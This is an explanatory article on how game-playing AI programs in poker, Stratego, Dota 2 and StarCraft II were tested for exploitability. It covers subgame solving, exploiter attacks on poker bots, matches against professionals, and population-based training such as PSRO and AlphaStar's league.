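Limit hold'em is small enough that Cepheus could come within 1 mbb (a thousandth of a big blind) per hand of perfect play. Programs for no-limit hold'em and Stratego, which are far larger games, aim for an equilibrium, but nobody can calculate how close they come. The evidence that they are hard to exploit therefore comes mostly from testing them against experts and against programs designed to exploit them.

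### Shrinking the game

A limit hold'em player never has more than three choices. In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips, and they start each hand with 20,000 in the version researchers use.

Programs therefore start from a smaller game, called an abstraction, as Libratus did for its blueprint. Libratus's abstraction included only some bet sizes, mostly simple fractions and multiples of the pot, so it might treat a bet of $101 as a bet of $100. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus sorted the 2.4 billion possible hands in the last betting round into 1.25 million groups, or about 1,900 hands per group.

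Both shortcuts create errors that an opponent can look for. A bet of $150 probably needs a different answer from a bet of $100 or $200, but a program that rounds will treat it as one of those two. Brown and Sandholm tested this in a small poker game with three bet sizes, one of which was missing from the program's abstraction. When the program rounded, a best response won 1,465 mbb a hand against it. When the program instead re-solved the rest of the hand with the actual bet included, a best response won 119 mbb a hand.

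### What makes subgame solving safe

A subgame is the rest of a hand, including all the private cards either player might hold. Solving one during play lets a poker program use much more detail than it could in advance, but the program can't solve the subgame as if the hand had started there.

Suppose each player has put one chip in the pot and the opponent can bet one more. The program's hand beats the opponent's weak hands and loses to the strong ones, and both kinds are equally likely. In equilibrium, the opponent bets with every strong hand and bluffs with a third of the weak ones, and the program calls two thirds of the time. Three quarters of the opponent's bets then come from strong hands, so calling loses an average of 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 1 chip, the same as folding.

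In unsafe subgame solving, the solver assumes the opponent's betting habits won't change. It therefore rates calling and folding as equally good and may fold every time. The opponent can then bluff with every weak hand and win a chip with each, instead of losing one by checking.

Safe solving makes no assumption about how the opponent will behave. It adds a choice at the start of the subgame, where the opponent can either play on or take the amount that their hand would earn against the blueprint. In the example, that amount is 5/3 chips for a strong hand and −1 for a weak one. Weak hands would earn 1 by playing on if the program always folded, and strong hands would earn 2 if it always called. The program must call exactly two thirds of the time to keep both kinds of hand from gaining by playing on. In a real game, the new solution separates cards and bets that the blueprint grouped together,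 so it can often make some of the opponent's hands worse off without helping the others.

The program has to estimate what each hand would earn. Brown and Sandholm proved that if every estimate is within Δ of the true value, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one that differs from the blueprint only in the subgames. They also calculated exploitability exactly in three small poker games, in mbb per hand:

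| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving did best in one game but made the program almost ten times as exploitable in another. Safe solving helped in all three.

Earlier safe methods were too cautious to win much, because they protected against hands that no sensible opponent would still hold, such as a two and a seven. Libratus let opponents with such hands gain a little in the subgame. Sandholm explains in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* that the program could safely give back whatever the opponent had already lost through mistakes in the hand. Libratus still used an unsafe method once in each hand, when it first reached the third betting round, and the safe method after that.

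### Polaris and Claudico

Poker programs had mixed results against professionals before Libratus. Polaris, a limit hold'em program from the University of Alberta, played Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in 2007 over four sessions of 500 hands. The two men played simultaneously in separate games, and each received the cards Polaris had in the other game, so adding their results cancelled much of the luck. They won two sessions, lost one and tied one. Their total profit was only $395, which could have come from one or two hands, according to the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*.

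An improved Polaris played seven professionals in 2008 and won three matches, lost two and tied one. In one match, Mark Newhouse finished $251,500 ahead while IJay Palansky, who had the opposite cards, finished $307,500 behind. *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch* (Harris, 2008) gives results for four of the matches, which total a profit of $100,500 for Polaris, or about 25 mbb a hand. Sessions of 500 hands gave the professionals little chance to find Polaris's large weaknesses. Polaris also switched between strategies according to how its opponent played, so what one player learned might not help the next.

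Claudico, a no-limit poker program from Carnegie Mellon, played 20,000 hands against each of four leading specialists in 2015. Bjorn Li, Doug Polk and Dong Kim finished ahead of it and Jason Les finished behind, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Card Player's *Poker Pros Win Contest Against World's Top Bot* reported that the four won a combined 732,700 chips, or more than 7,300 big blinds, which is about 92 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand.

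The university called the result a statistical tie. If luck played as large a part as it did in the later Libratus match, two equally strong sides would finish at least this far apart about one time in fifteen. The professionals were therefore probably better, but the match didn't prove it. Les said he eventually found weaknesses in Claudico that he could exploit. Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI* adds that he beat it in the end, but according to the university's tally he lost by $80,482.

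### The Libratus match

Kim and Les returned in 2017 to play Libratus, together with Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. All four specialized in two-player no-limit hold'em. They lost 147 mbb a hand over 120,000 hands, a total of $1,766,250 in chips, and Libratus beat each of them. If the hands were independent, luck alone would produce such a result about twice in 10,000 matches. The hands weren't fully independent, because both sides changed their play, but the margin is large enough that this hardly matters.

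The four professionals played for shares of a $200,000 prize pool, not for the chips. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the other $120,000 depended on how much better each did than the worst of the four. Aupperlee reported that first place earned about $75,000. The professionals had good reason to play well, but the prizes rewarded beating one another rather than Libratus. A player who found a weakness in the program could have earned more by keeping it secret. They shared their notes every day, however, so the incentives don't seem to have hurt their search for weaknesses much.

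Carnegie Mellon University reported that the professionals also began to play more aggressively in the early rounds. This was sensible because Libratus was strongest late in a hand, where it solved subgames without grouping any cards. In the first two rounds, it usually followed its blueprint and rounded unfamiliar bets to the nearest size in that blueprint.

The overnight module worked on the same weakness:

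1. Each day it collected the bet sizes that the professionals had used most in the first round.
2. It chose three of them, giving priority to sizes that were common and far from any in the blueprint.
3. It computed a new strategy for the play after each of these bets.
4. By morning, it added the ones that it had solved accurately enough. Large gaps sometimes took more than a night.

Most earlier poker programs that learned from their opponents tried to find and exploit those opponents' mistakes. Libratus mainly used the professionals' bets to decide which part of its own strategy to improve, and the additions worked against any opponent. As a partial exception, some of the additions depended on the opponent using a particular bet size, and Libratus played them only against someone who used that size most of the time.

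Libratus won at a higher rate later in the match, which is consistent with the professionals falling further behind. After 49,240 hands it led by $459,154, according to Spice and Allen, or 93 mbb a hand. Over the remaining hands it won about 185 mbb a hand. But luck could easily account for a difference of this size, and losing players may also take more risks, so the score can't show how much the nightly repairs contributed. Sandholm told Communications of the ACM that the blueprint, the subgame solver and the repair module had all improved since Claudico.

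### A simple exploiter beats strong poker bots

By the time Libratus played, researchers had good evidence that a poker program could do well in tournaments and still be very exploitable. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced an attack called local best response, which requires no training but needs to query the program's strategy.

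The attacker keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands that the program might hold. After every action, it asks how likely the program was to act that way with each hand and updates the probabilities. It then picks the action with the highest expected profit, on the assumption that nobody will bet again. If there is no bet to match, the expected profit from betting an amount a is

f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + a) − (1 − w) × a],

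where f is the chance that the program folds and w is the attacker's chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds, the attacker bets 10, the program folds half the time and the attacker wins 40% of the rest. The bet earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10) = 6 big blinds. If the attacker's overall chance of winning is 50%, checking earns only 5, so it bets.

A true best response would plan further ahead and win at least as much, so the attacker's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs, including the second- and third-place programs from the 2016 annual computer poker championship. They also tested one program that did not group cards but used very few bet sizes. The table gives the attacker's winnings in mbb per hand.

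| Program | Attacker only folds or calls | Attacker chooses from 56 bets in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |
| No card grouping | −424 | 2,403 |

All five programs lost more to the stronger attacker than the 750 mbb a hand they would have lost by folding every hand. The margins in matches among the top three programs of 2016 had all been under 24 mbb a hand. Slumbot had beaten Act1 but lost more to the attacker.

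The competition programs lost to the attacker mainly because of card grouping. Against most of them, the attacker won nearly as much when it used only bets already in their abstractions, which the programs did not have to round. The program without card grouping was vulnerable to bets outside its abstraction instead. The attacker lost 536 mbb a hand to it when limited to bets in the abstraction, but won 2,403 mbb a hand when it could use other sizes.

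Some changes improve a program's tournament results but make it easier to exploit. Libratus's blueprint lost to the 2016 champion, Baby Tartanian8, by 8 mbb a hand, but won by 18 after Brown and Sandholm removed unlikely actions from it. They warn that removing these actions makes a program's play more predictable, and the full version of Libratus didn't remove them in the last two betting rounds.

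People can't copy this attack directly because it requires the program's probabilities for every hand the program might hold, and a human opponent sees the program's cards only when they are shown at the end of some hands. Claudico's opponents beat it by about 92 mbb a hand, far less than 3,000.

Libratus avoided both faults in the later rounds because it distinguished every hand and computed a new response to every bet. Brown and Sandholm's exact tests suggest that this makes a large difference, but those tests used small games. Libratus still relied on the blueprint's rounding in the early rounds, and nobody could calculate how exploitable the whole program was.

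DeepStack, a program from a team that included Lisý and Bowling, solved a subgame at every decision from the first round on. When the rest of the hand was too long to solve, it looked part of the way ahead and used a neural network to estimate what each hand was worth from there. In an online experiment, it beat professionals who didn't specialize in the two-player game. Its developers ran local best response against it, and the attacker lost in every version they tried. DeepStack did much better on this test than the older programs, but the result doesn't prove that it was close to equilibrium, because the attacker had also lost to the program without card grouping until it was allowed other bet sizes.

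### Pluribus at a six-player table

Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus (2019) also combined a blueprint with search during play. It had no equilibrium guarantee in six-player poker, so its results are the only evidence of its strength.

In one format, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. The players used fixed aliases, so everyone could follow each opponent's habits from day to day, and they shared $50,000 according to their results. Pluribus won 48 mbb a hand, with a standard error of 25. In the other format, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, which could not cooperate with one another. The program won 32 mbb a hand, with a standard error of 15.

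Both results suggest that the program was stronger than the professionals, but they are also consistent with a true advantage close to zero or twice the measured one. The professionals in the first format also averaged fewer than 4,000 hands each, compared with 30,000 each against Libratus. They therefore had much less time to find a weakness, so the matches are only modest evidence of lasting dominance.

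### Stratego without search and with it

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, too many for the subgame solvers used in poker, which have to keep track of every possibility.

DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) did not use search. Its training penalized moving away from a reference policy, so that self-play would settle on a policy instead of cycling through strategies. That policy became the next reference, and repeating this moved the program toward an equilibrium. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon and ranked third among the site's human players, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

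Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that this test was easy. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and the final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program, let alone one with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness or try the same idea twice. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won. Sokota and colleagues have an interest in criticizing DeepNash because they built a rival program, but the championship results support their criticism.

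Their program, Ataraxos, searches without listing every arrangement. A second network, trained on self-play games, guesses the opponent's hidden pieces from what the player can see. Before each move, the program does the following:

1. It draws many possible arrangements from this network.
2. It tries each candidate move in them and lets its policy play both sides for up to 40 moves.
3. It averages the estimated values of the positions it reaches.
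4. It shifts its policy toward the moves that did best, but only by a limited amount, and picks a move at random from the new probabilities.

Search raised Ataraxos's rating from 2,095 to 2,218, but search without the penalty for moving away from the trained policy lowered it to 1,733. The search is built on the assumption that the opponent will play like Ataraxos, so without the penalty it finds moves that work only against such an opponent.

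Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most successful Stratego player ever, played 20 games against Ataraxos. Sokota and colleagues spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare between them, and told him that the program would not adapt to him. He received $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. At the 2025 world championship, visitors won two of 40 games against Ataraxos.

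This is a much better test than DeepNash's, because a leading expert knew the program was frozen and had time to use that knowledge. But it doesn't show that search made the difference, because Ataraxos also used a different training method. Its training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash. The two programs never played each other, because DeepMind said DeepNash's code no longer worked.

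Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per player, gives a closer comparison. Ataraxos first played Niemeijer without search, because its second network wasn't ready, and then played him again with search.

| Opponent | Search | Ataraxos's wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg, ranked fourth | No | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot, ranked third | No | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Niemeijer, ranked first | No | 26 | 21 | 3 |
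| Niemeijer, ranked first | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Niemeijer did worse in the second series, although his 50 games in the first should have helped him, since both versions used the same policy to place their pieces and played in a similar style. Counting draws as half a win, Ataraxos's score rose from 55% to 67%. Two equally strong versions would differ by at least this much about one time in five, so search probably improved its play, but this is uncertain. The three series without search are just as important, because in each an expert had 50 games to study a frozen policy and still lost.

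None of these people could run Ataraxos on positions of their choice or train an attacker against it, as Wang's team did with KataGo. Sokota and colleagues have since published the code, so other researchers can run this harder test.

### The cost of playing safe

Libratus and Ataraxos gave up some possible gains by not trying to exploit their opponents' mistakes. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) measured how much a less cautious program can win in two toy poker games, Kuhn and Leduc. The program adjusts its play using the record of all earlier hands against the same opponent. It trained against strong copies of itself, older and weaker copies, and scripted players with obvious faults, such as folding too often or raising with almost any hand.

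In Leduc poker, AlphaExploitem won 1.10 big blinds a hand from the scripted players it had trained against and 1.16 from others it had never met. When the researchers hid the earlier hands from it, its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52. A safe equilibrium strategy won even less against both groups, under half of what AlphaExploitem won when it could see the earlier hands, but these opponents were much weaker than any professional.

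Murgoci and colleagues tested whether AlphaExploitem had become easy to exploit by playing it against an equilibrium strategy, and in Leduc it came close to breaking even. This is a poor test of safety, because a player who always chooses rock in rock, paper, scissors also breaks even against an equilibrium strategy, despite being easy to beat. Measuring AlphaExploitem's exploitability would require a best response to its full strategy, including how it adapts. An opponent playing that response might fold too often for a hundred hands so that the program starts bluffing more, and then call its bluffs.

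## Real-time games played without search

OpenAI Five and DeepMind's AlphaStar, the best-known programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, chose their actions during games directly from a learned policy. Both beat professional players but also lost to some.

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base, and each player controls one hero. StarCraft II is usually a game between two players, who gather resources, build armies and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. In both games everyone acts at the same time, and players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings.

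### Why these programs did not search

A Go engine can work out the position after a move almost instantly, but Dota's rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Berner and colleagues ran their training games at about half normal speed because they could then run slightly more than twice as many at once. Even if a copy of the game ran ten times faster than normal, simulating one plan ten seconds ahead would take a second, and OpenAI Five has to make seven or eight decisions in that time.

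The number of possible actions adds to the problem. A hero with 8,000 possible actions has 64 million possible sequences of two actions, each covering about a quarter of a second of play. AlphaStar has about 10^26 possible actions at each step. A policy could narrow these down to a few promising ones, as it does in Go, but search would still have to look thousands of steps ahead to reach the payoff of many plans.

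A search would also have to guess what the opponent is doing out of sight. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) write in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar's approach avoids the problems imperfect models cause for search. Most earlier StarCraft programs combined hand-written rules with other techniques, including search, and none had beaten a professional.

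OpenAI Five did use search to choose its heroes before some matches. The two teams take turns choosing. The 17 heroes that OpenAI allowed make about 4.9 million possible pairs of teams, few enough to estimate the program's chance of winning with each pair in advance. At each turn, a minimax search picked the hero with the best guaranteed result. In the first game against OG, the world champions, the program's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first choice. The machine learning researcher Irpan (2019) pointed out that this method would not work with the full set of heroes, which allows about 2 × 10^16 pairs.

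### One decision by OpenAI Five

Suppose an enemy hero comes out of an unseen part of the map toward one of the program's heroes. The program responds in five steps:

1. Observation: on every fourth frame, the game sends the program data on up to 189 units, including their positions and recent health. For an enemy hero out of sight, the program gets the last visible data and the time since then.
2. Encoding: the network condenses all this into one list of numbers that summarizes the situation.
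3. Memory: a long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of network that carries information from one step to the next, combines the summary with what it has stored. Each of the five heroes has a copy of the network with the same weights but its own memory.
4. Choice: the network gives probabilities to the available kinds of action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, and to the possible targets. The program then picks an action and a target at random according to these probabilities.
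5. Action: the game keeps running during the calculation, so the hero responds between 167 and 267 milliseconds after the enemy appears.

The network also estimates the chance of winning, but the program does not use this estimate to compare actions during play.

AlphaStar works in a similar way, but it also chooses when to look at the game again. It waits 370 milliseconds on average and sometimes several seconds, so it can respond late to a surprise.

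### Adapting with fixed weights

The program's weights stay the same during a match, but its memory changes, so it can respond differently to the same scene depending on what came before. Berner and colleagues trained small additional networks to predict, from OpenAI Five's memory, which buildings each hero would help to destroy. In the first game against OG, the predictions for two heroes rose as the heroes attacked a tower and fell to zero when OG's players chased them away.

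Training had already taught the network this kind of response. A fixed network has more difficulty learning an opponent's habits over a whole game. OpenAI Five's memory could last that long, but training adjusted the network over stretches of only 16 steps, or about two seconds, which may have made long-term habits harder to pick up. A human team can also discuss a defeat and return with a new plan, while a fixed network starts the next game with the same policy.

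OpenAI Five cannot spend extra computation on an unfamiliar situation the way a Go engine can by running a longer search. OpenAI Five gets a new observation every eighth of a second, but it processes each one with the same weights. If those weights produce a wrong action in an unfamiliar situation, the next action will probably be wrong too.

OpenAI Five also followed hand-written rules for some decisions. In matches it always bought the same main items for a given hero, whereas people often buy items to counter their opponents' play. The rules, rather than the lack of search, caused this limit on adaptation.

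### Matches against professionals

The table lists the main staged matches. It draws on Berner and colleagues for Dota 2 and DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) for StarCraft II. In Dota 2, a courier is a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes.

| Date | Opponent | Program's result | Version and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2 wins, 1 loss | Dota 7.16, several couriers; audience chose the heroes in game 3 |
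| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | 1 win, 2 losses | Dota 7.16, several couriers |
| August 22–23, 2018 | paiN Gaming and Chinese Legends | 2 losses | Dota 7.19, hero teams set in advance |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 wins | Dota 7.19 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 wins | Dota 7.19 and 7.20; both sides had the same heroes in two games |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3 wins | Dota 7.20d |
| April 2019 | OG | 2 wins | Dota 7.21d, 17 heroes |
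| December 2018 | TLO | 5 wins | StarCraft 4.6.2, one map, one race, no camera |
| December 2018 | MaNa | 5 wins | Same conditions, after another week of training |
| January 2019 | MaNa | 1 loss | New program with a camera, trained for seven days |

The last two Dota losses came at The International, the game's world championship. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the program kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* (2018) describes both human teams putting the program's heroes in situations they could not escape.

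In August, OpenAI Five lost five games, all longer than 35 minutes, and won three that took between 17 and 25 minutes. Early in its training, it relied on large group fights. It won quickly if they went well, but opponents who avoided them could pull far ahead, and the program had no way to recover. Later versions gathered resources when behind, and in October the program won two 48-minute games.

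OpenAI Five won both games against OG in April 2019, although WIN.gg reported that OG tried to exploit its weaknesses. OpenAI had moved the program to a new version of Dota only eight days earlier. A team with an even chance in each game would win both a quarter of the time, so the match alone is weak evidence of how OG would have done with more practice.

AlphaStar's first opponents were Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. StarCraft players choose one of three races, each with its own units, and AlphaStar could play only Protoss against Protoss. MaNa specialized in Protoss, but TLO normally played another race. AlphaStar could observe every visible unit on the map at once, while people have to move a camera to see them all. DeepMind also used a different network from a league of competing programs for each game in a series, so each player had only one game to find a weakness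 in any network.

In January 2019, MaNa played a new version of AlphaStar that had to control a camera. He flew a transport into its base to attack, and the program turned its main army around to defend. He then picked up his units and left, and returned when the army set out again. A strong human player would usually leave a few units behind to deal with such raids. The repeated raids gave MaNa time to build Immortals, heavy units that are effective against the Stalkers in AlphaStar's army, and he won.

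A similar match in League of Legends, another five-on-five game, was due in 2026. In November 2025 Elon Musk challenged the best human team to play Grok 5, a model from his company xAI. T1, which had just won its third straight world championship, replied that it was ready, according to lolnow.gg's *Elon Musk wants Grok 5 to play against the “best human team”* (2025). TweakTown's *Elon Musk challenges the best League of Legends team to vs Grok* says Grok would play from live images of the game, with limits on its reaction speed. Neither side appears to have announced a result by early December 2026.

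### What the public games measured

During the four days when anyone could play OpenAI Five, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and the program won 99.4% of them. Excluding the 3,140 games that people abandoned, it won 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games. ONE Esports reported that one team won ten games in a row by split-pushing, which means attacking buildings in different parts of the map instead of gathering for a large fight. AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service. Its final version won 61 of 90 games and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server.

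OpenAI opened its program to the public partly to find out how exploitable it was, but teams played only about 2.3 games each on average, so the 99.4% win rate mostly measures how the program did against people with little practice playing it. The ten straight wins are better evidence of whether it could be exploited. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts, so this team had probably found a method that worked.

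Battle.net matches players with opponents of similar strength, so AlphaStar's 61 wins in 90 games are consistent with a very high rank. Its opponents didn't know which player was AlphaStar, and DeepMind stopped an earlier round of tests after its anonymity was compromised. Vinyals and colleagues say the results do not directly measure how well people could exploit the program if they played it repeatedly.

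Judging by its rating, AlphaStar was also not yet better than the best humans under these conditions. Between about 60 and 220 players on the European server were rated higher, depending on AlphaStar's race. TLO was rated about 6,334, compared with 6,275 for AlphaStar's best race. In DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* article (October 2019), MaNa said he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses. Some of its defeats may simply have come from playing stronger opponents.

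### Whether search would have prevented the defeats

The best test would be to play the same policy against the same tactic with and without search, as researchers did with KataGo. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind published such a comparison, and the other possible causes differ from match to match.

OpenAI (2018) reported that the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for the program in the third game of the first match of August 2018. This probably explains that loss better than anything the program did during play. OpenAI updated the game and switched to a single courier only four or five days before the first match at The International. The team also changed the learning rate by hand in the final days, and later concluded that people under time pressure are bad at choosing such settings. But Team Secret had already won two games under the old rules, when the program could choose its own heroes,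 so late changes cannot explain all the losses.

After August, OpenAI Five won all 12 of its staged games without adding search during play. OpenAI had enlarged the network by doubling its memory and trained it for several more months, which may have been enough to improve its results. The opponents changed too, and none played more than four games, so they had little time to find new weaknesses.

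Berner and colleagues then trained another program from scratch using the final rules and network design. It won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which showed that a policy without search could become much stronger than the one that beat OG. But that win rate measures ordinary strength, and the public never had a chance to look for weaknesses in the new program.

The hero pool was limited in both the wins and the defeats, so the limit does not explain the defeats. It probably helped the program by leaving people fewer unusual combinations to try. In early training, using 80 heroes instead of 17 slowed learning by only about 20%, so OpenAI might have been able to support many more heroes, but it never tested such a program against professionals.

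MaNa's win has at least three other possible explanations, one of which is that the new program used a camera. Among networks trained only to imitate people, those without a camera beat StarCraft's strongest standard built-in opponent 96% of the time, and those with one did so 87% of the time. But DeepMind estimated that the new program was almost as strong as a version without a camera. The machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, quoted by Packt Hub (2019), suspected that the camera was not the main reason for the defeat.

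Shorter training may also have mattered, since DeepMind trained the new program for seven days and the original league for 14. The third explanation is chance. A program with a 70% chance of beating MaNa in each game would have a 30% chance of losing a single game and about a 17% chance of winning all five games of a match. The change from 5–0 to 0–1 is therefore weak evidence that the program had become worse.

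The way MaNa won is more informative than the score, because AlphaStar kept making the same mistake of sending its whole army home. A search might have compared this with sending only part of the army, but to find the better choice it would have had to predict that MaNa would leave and come back, and to judge correctly how much the lost time would matter. KataGo shows that a search can repeat an error when it relies on a faulty evaluation.

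The split-pushing team's repeated wins against the fully trained version of OpenAI Five are the best evidence of a lasting weakness, since no recent interface change explains them. Search might have helped the program defend several places at once, but so might more training against teams that avoid large fights, or more freedom in buying items. OpenAI switched the program off on April 22, 2019, the day after the public games ended, so nobody could test these possibilities against the same tactic.

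## Training against exploiters and populations of opponents

OpenAI Five trained against current and older copies of itself, but one team still found a tactic that beat it ten times in a row. Developers can look for such tactics before release by training exploiters, which are agents optimized only to beat the program. The program then trains against these exploiters. Together, the program, its exploiters and saved copies of both form a population. If this population includes the counter-strategies that people are likely to find, the program will already have trained against them.

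### How self-play cycles and forgets

A program that trains only against its latest copy can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock, paper, scissors. It can also forget how to counter a tactic that its copies no longer use, because it stops practicing the response and later training can overwrite it. An opponent who brings the tactic back may then win easily. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) describes a related problem, in which policies that train together can overfit to one another and do badly against policies they haven't met.

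Fictitious play, a method from 1951, deals with both problems by training each new policy against all earlier ones, each equally often. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player's history starts with rock. Paper is the best reply until it makes up more than two thirds of the history, when scissors becomes the best reply. The latest choice keeps cycling through the three moves, but the average over the history approaches one third for each. In any two-player zero-sum game, this average approaches a Nash equilibrium if every new policy is an exact best response. To play the average, a program picks one saved version at random before each game and uses it throughout.

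### Double oracle on rock, paper, scissors

Fictitious play gives a poor early policy as much weight as a good late one. The double oracle algorithm chooses the weights by solving a smaller game in which each player may use only the strategies found so far. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, using the example of a robot planning a path while an adversary places sensors.

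The table gives the row player's payoff in rock, paper, scissors.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Both players start with rock alone:

1. With only rock available, the equilibrium is to play rock. The best response in the full game is paper, so each player adds paper.
2. With rock and paper available, the equilibrium is always to play paper, because paper beats rock. The best response is scissors, so each player adds scissors.
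3. With all three available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No reply earns more than zero against this mixture, so the algorithm stops.

The exploitability of the equilibrium is 1 after the first step, still 1 after the second and 0 after the third. Adding paper therefore gave no protection against a best response. Testing the two-strategy population only against its own members would not have revealed this, because neither strategy beats paper.

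The algorithm always finishes if the best responses are exact. Each round before the last must add a new strategy for at least one player, and a finite game has finitely many. If neither best response is new, neither player can gain by changing, so the current pair of strategies is an equilibrium. But the number of rounds can be enormous, as Zhang and Sandholm (2024) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*. In one of their games, both players pick a number and the higher one wins a point, or two points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to pick the highest number allowed. The best response to the current population is always one more than its highest number, so that number rises by only one each round. With numbers of 20 binary digits, a run that starts in the lower half of the range needs more than 500,000 rounds.

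Zhang and Sandholm note that the method is usually much faster in practice and often gives strong results after tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games.

### Policy-space response oracles

Nobody can calculate an exact best response in StarCraft or Go. Lanctot and colleagues therefore replaced it with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and called the result policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It works as follows:

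1. The population starts with one policy for each player, which moves at random.
2. The policies play one another, and the average results go into a payoff table.
3. A solver uses the table to choose a mixture, which is a probability for each policy in the population.
4. For each player, a new policy trains against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture. This is the approximate best response.
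5. The new policies join the population, further games fill in the missing parts of the table, and the process repeats from step 3.

A mixture that puts all its weight on the newest policy gives a form of self-play, equal weights give fictitious play, and an equilibrium of the payoff table gives double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues preferred mixtures that give every policy at least a small probability. An equilibrium mixture may leave out many policies, and a new policy trained only against it gets no practice in parts of the game that the mixture never reaches.

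When the responses are only approximate, there is no longer a proof that the final mixture is safe. Suppose the value of the game is zero and the newest policy wins only 0.02 points a game against the mixture. If the developers knew that no policy could do more than 0.01 better, they would know the mixture loses at most 0.03. In a large game they don't know this, so 0.02 is only a lower bound on how much the mixture could lose. The process may stop because the mixture is hard to beat or because training failed to find a policy that beats it.

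Each round also takes a lot of compute because it requires a new training run. The attacker that found the cyclic attack on KataGo used 14% of KataGo's own training compute, so seven such runs would use about as much compute as training KataGo. The payoff table also grows with each round. With 100 policies on each side, it has 10,000 entries, and each takes many games to estimate.

### AlphaStar's league

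AlphaStar trained with a parallel version of this process, which Vinyals and colleagues call a league. Twelve agents learned together for 44 days. Each of StarCraft's three races had a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters. Frozen copies of these agents regularly joined the league as new opponents, and it had almost 900 players by the end.

| Agent | Opponents | When the league saves a copy | Reset |
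|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all saved players; 15% old main agents it can no longer beat and old main exploiters | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents; while it wins under 20% of games, half its games are against their older copies | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | After every copy |
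| League exploiter | All saved players | When it beats every saved player in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | After a quarter of copies |

A reset returns an agent to the network that all twelve started from, which had learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Without resets, an exploiter that has found one weakness could keep using it indefinitely. After a reset, it has to search again and may find a different one. Main exploiters target the main agents, while league exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat, and neither type has to be good against other opponents.

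The main agents are the ones DeepMind wanted to keep. They play 35% of their training games against themselves, which makes them improve quickly, and 15% against opponents they can no longer beat, which directly counters forgetting.

Choosing saved opponents at random would waste most games on players that the agent already beats. The league uses prioritized fictitious self-play, in which agent A meets saved player B with probability

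f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum runs over all the candidates C. The usual weighting function is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, so an opponent that A always beats gets no games. A higher p concentrates practice on the hardest opponents.

Suppose a league has 900 players, and a main agent beats 899 of them 95% of the time but beats the other, an exploiter, only 10% of the time. Equal weights would give the exploiter one game in 900, so the agent would almost never practice against the strategy that beats it, even though its overall win rate would be nearly 95%. With p = 2, the exploiter's weight is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81, and the others together have a weight of 899 × (1 − 0.95)², or about 2.25. The exploiter gets about 26% of the games.

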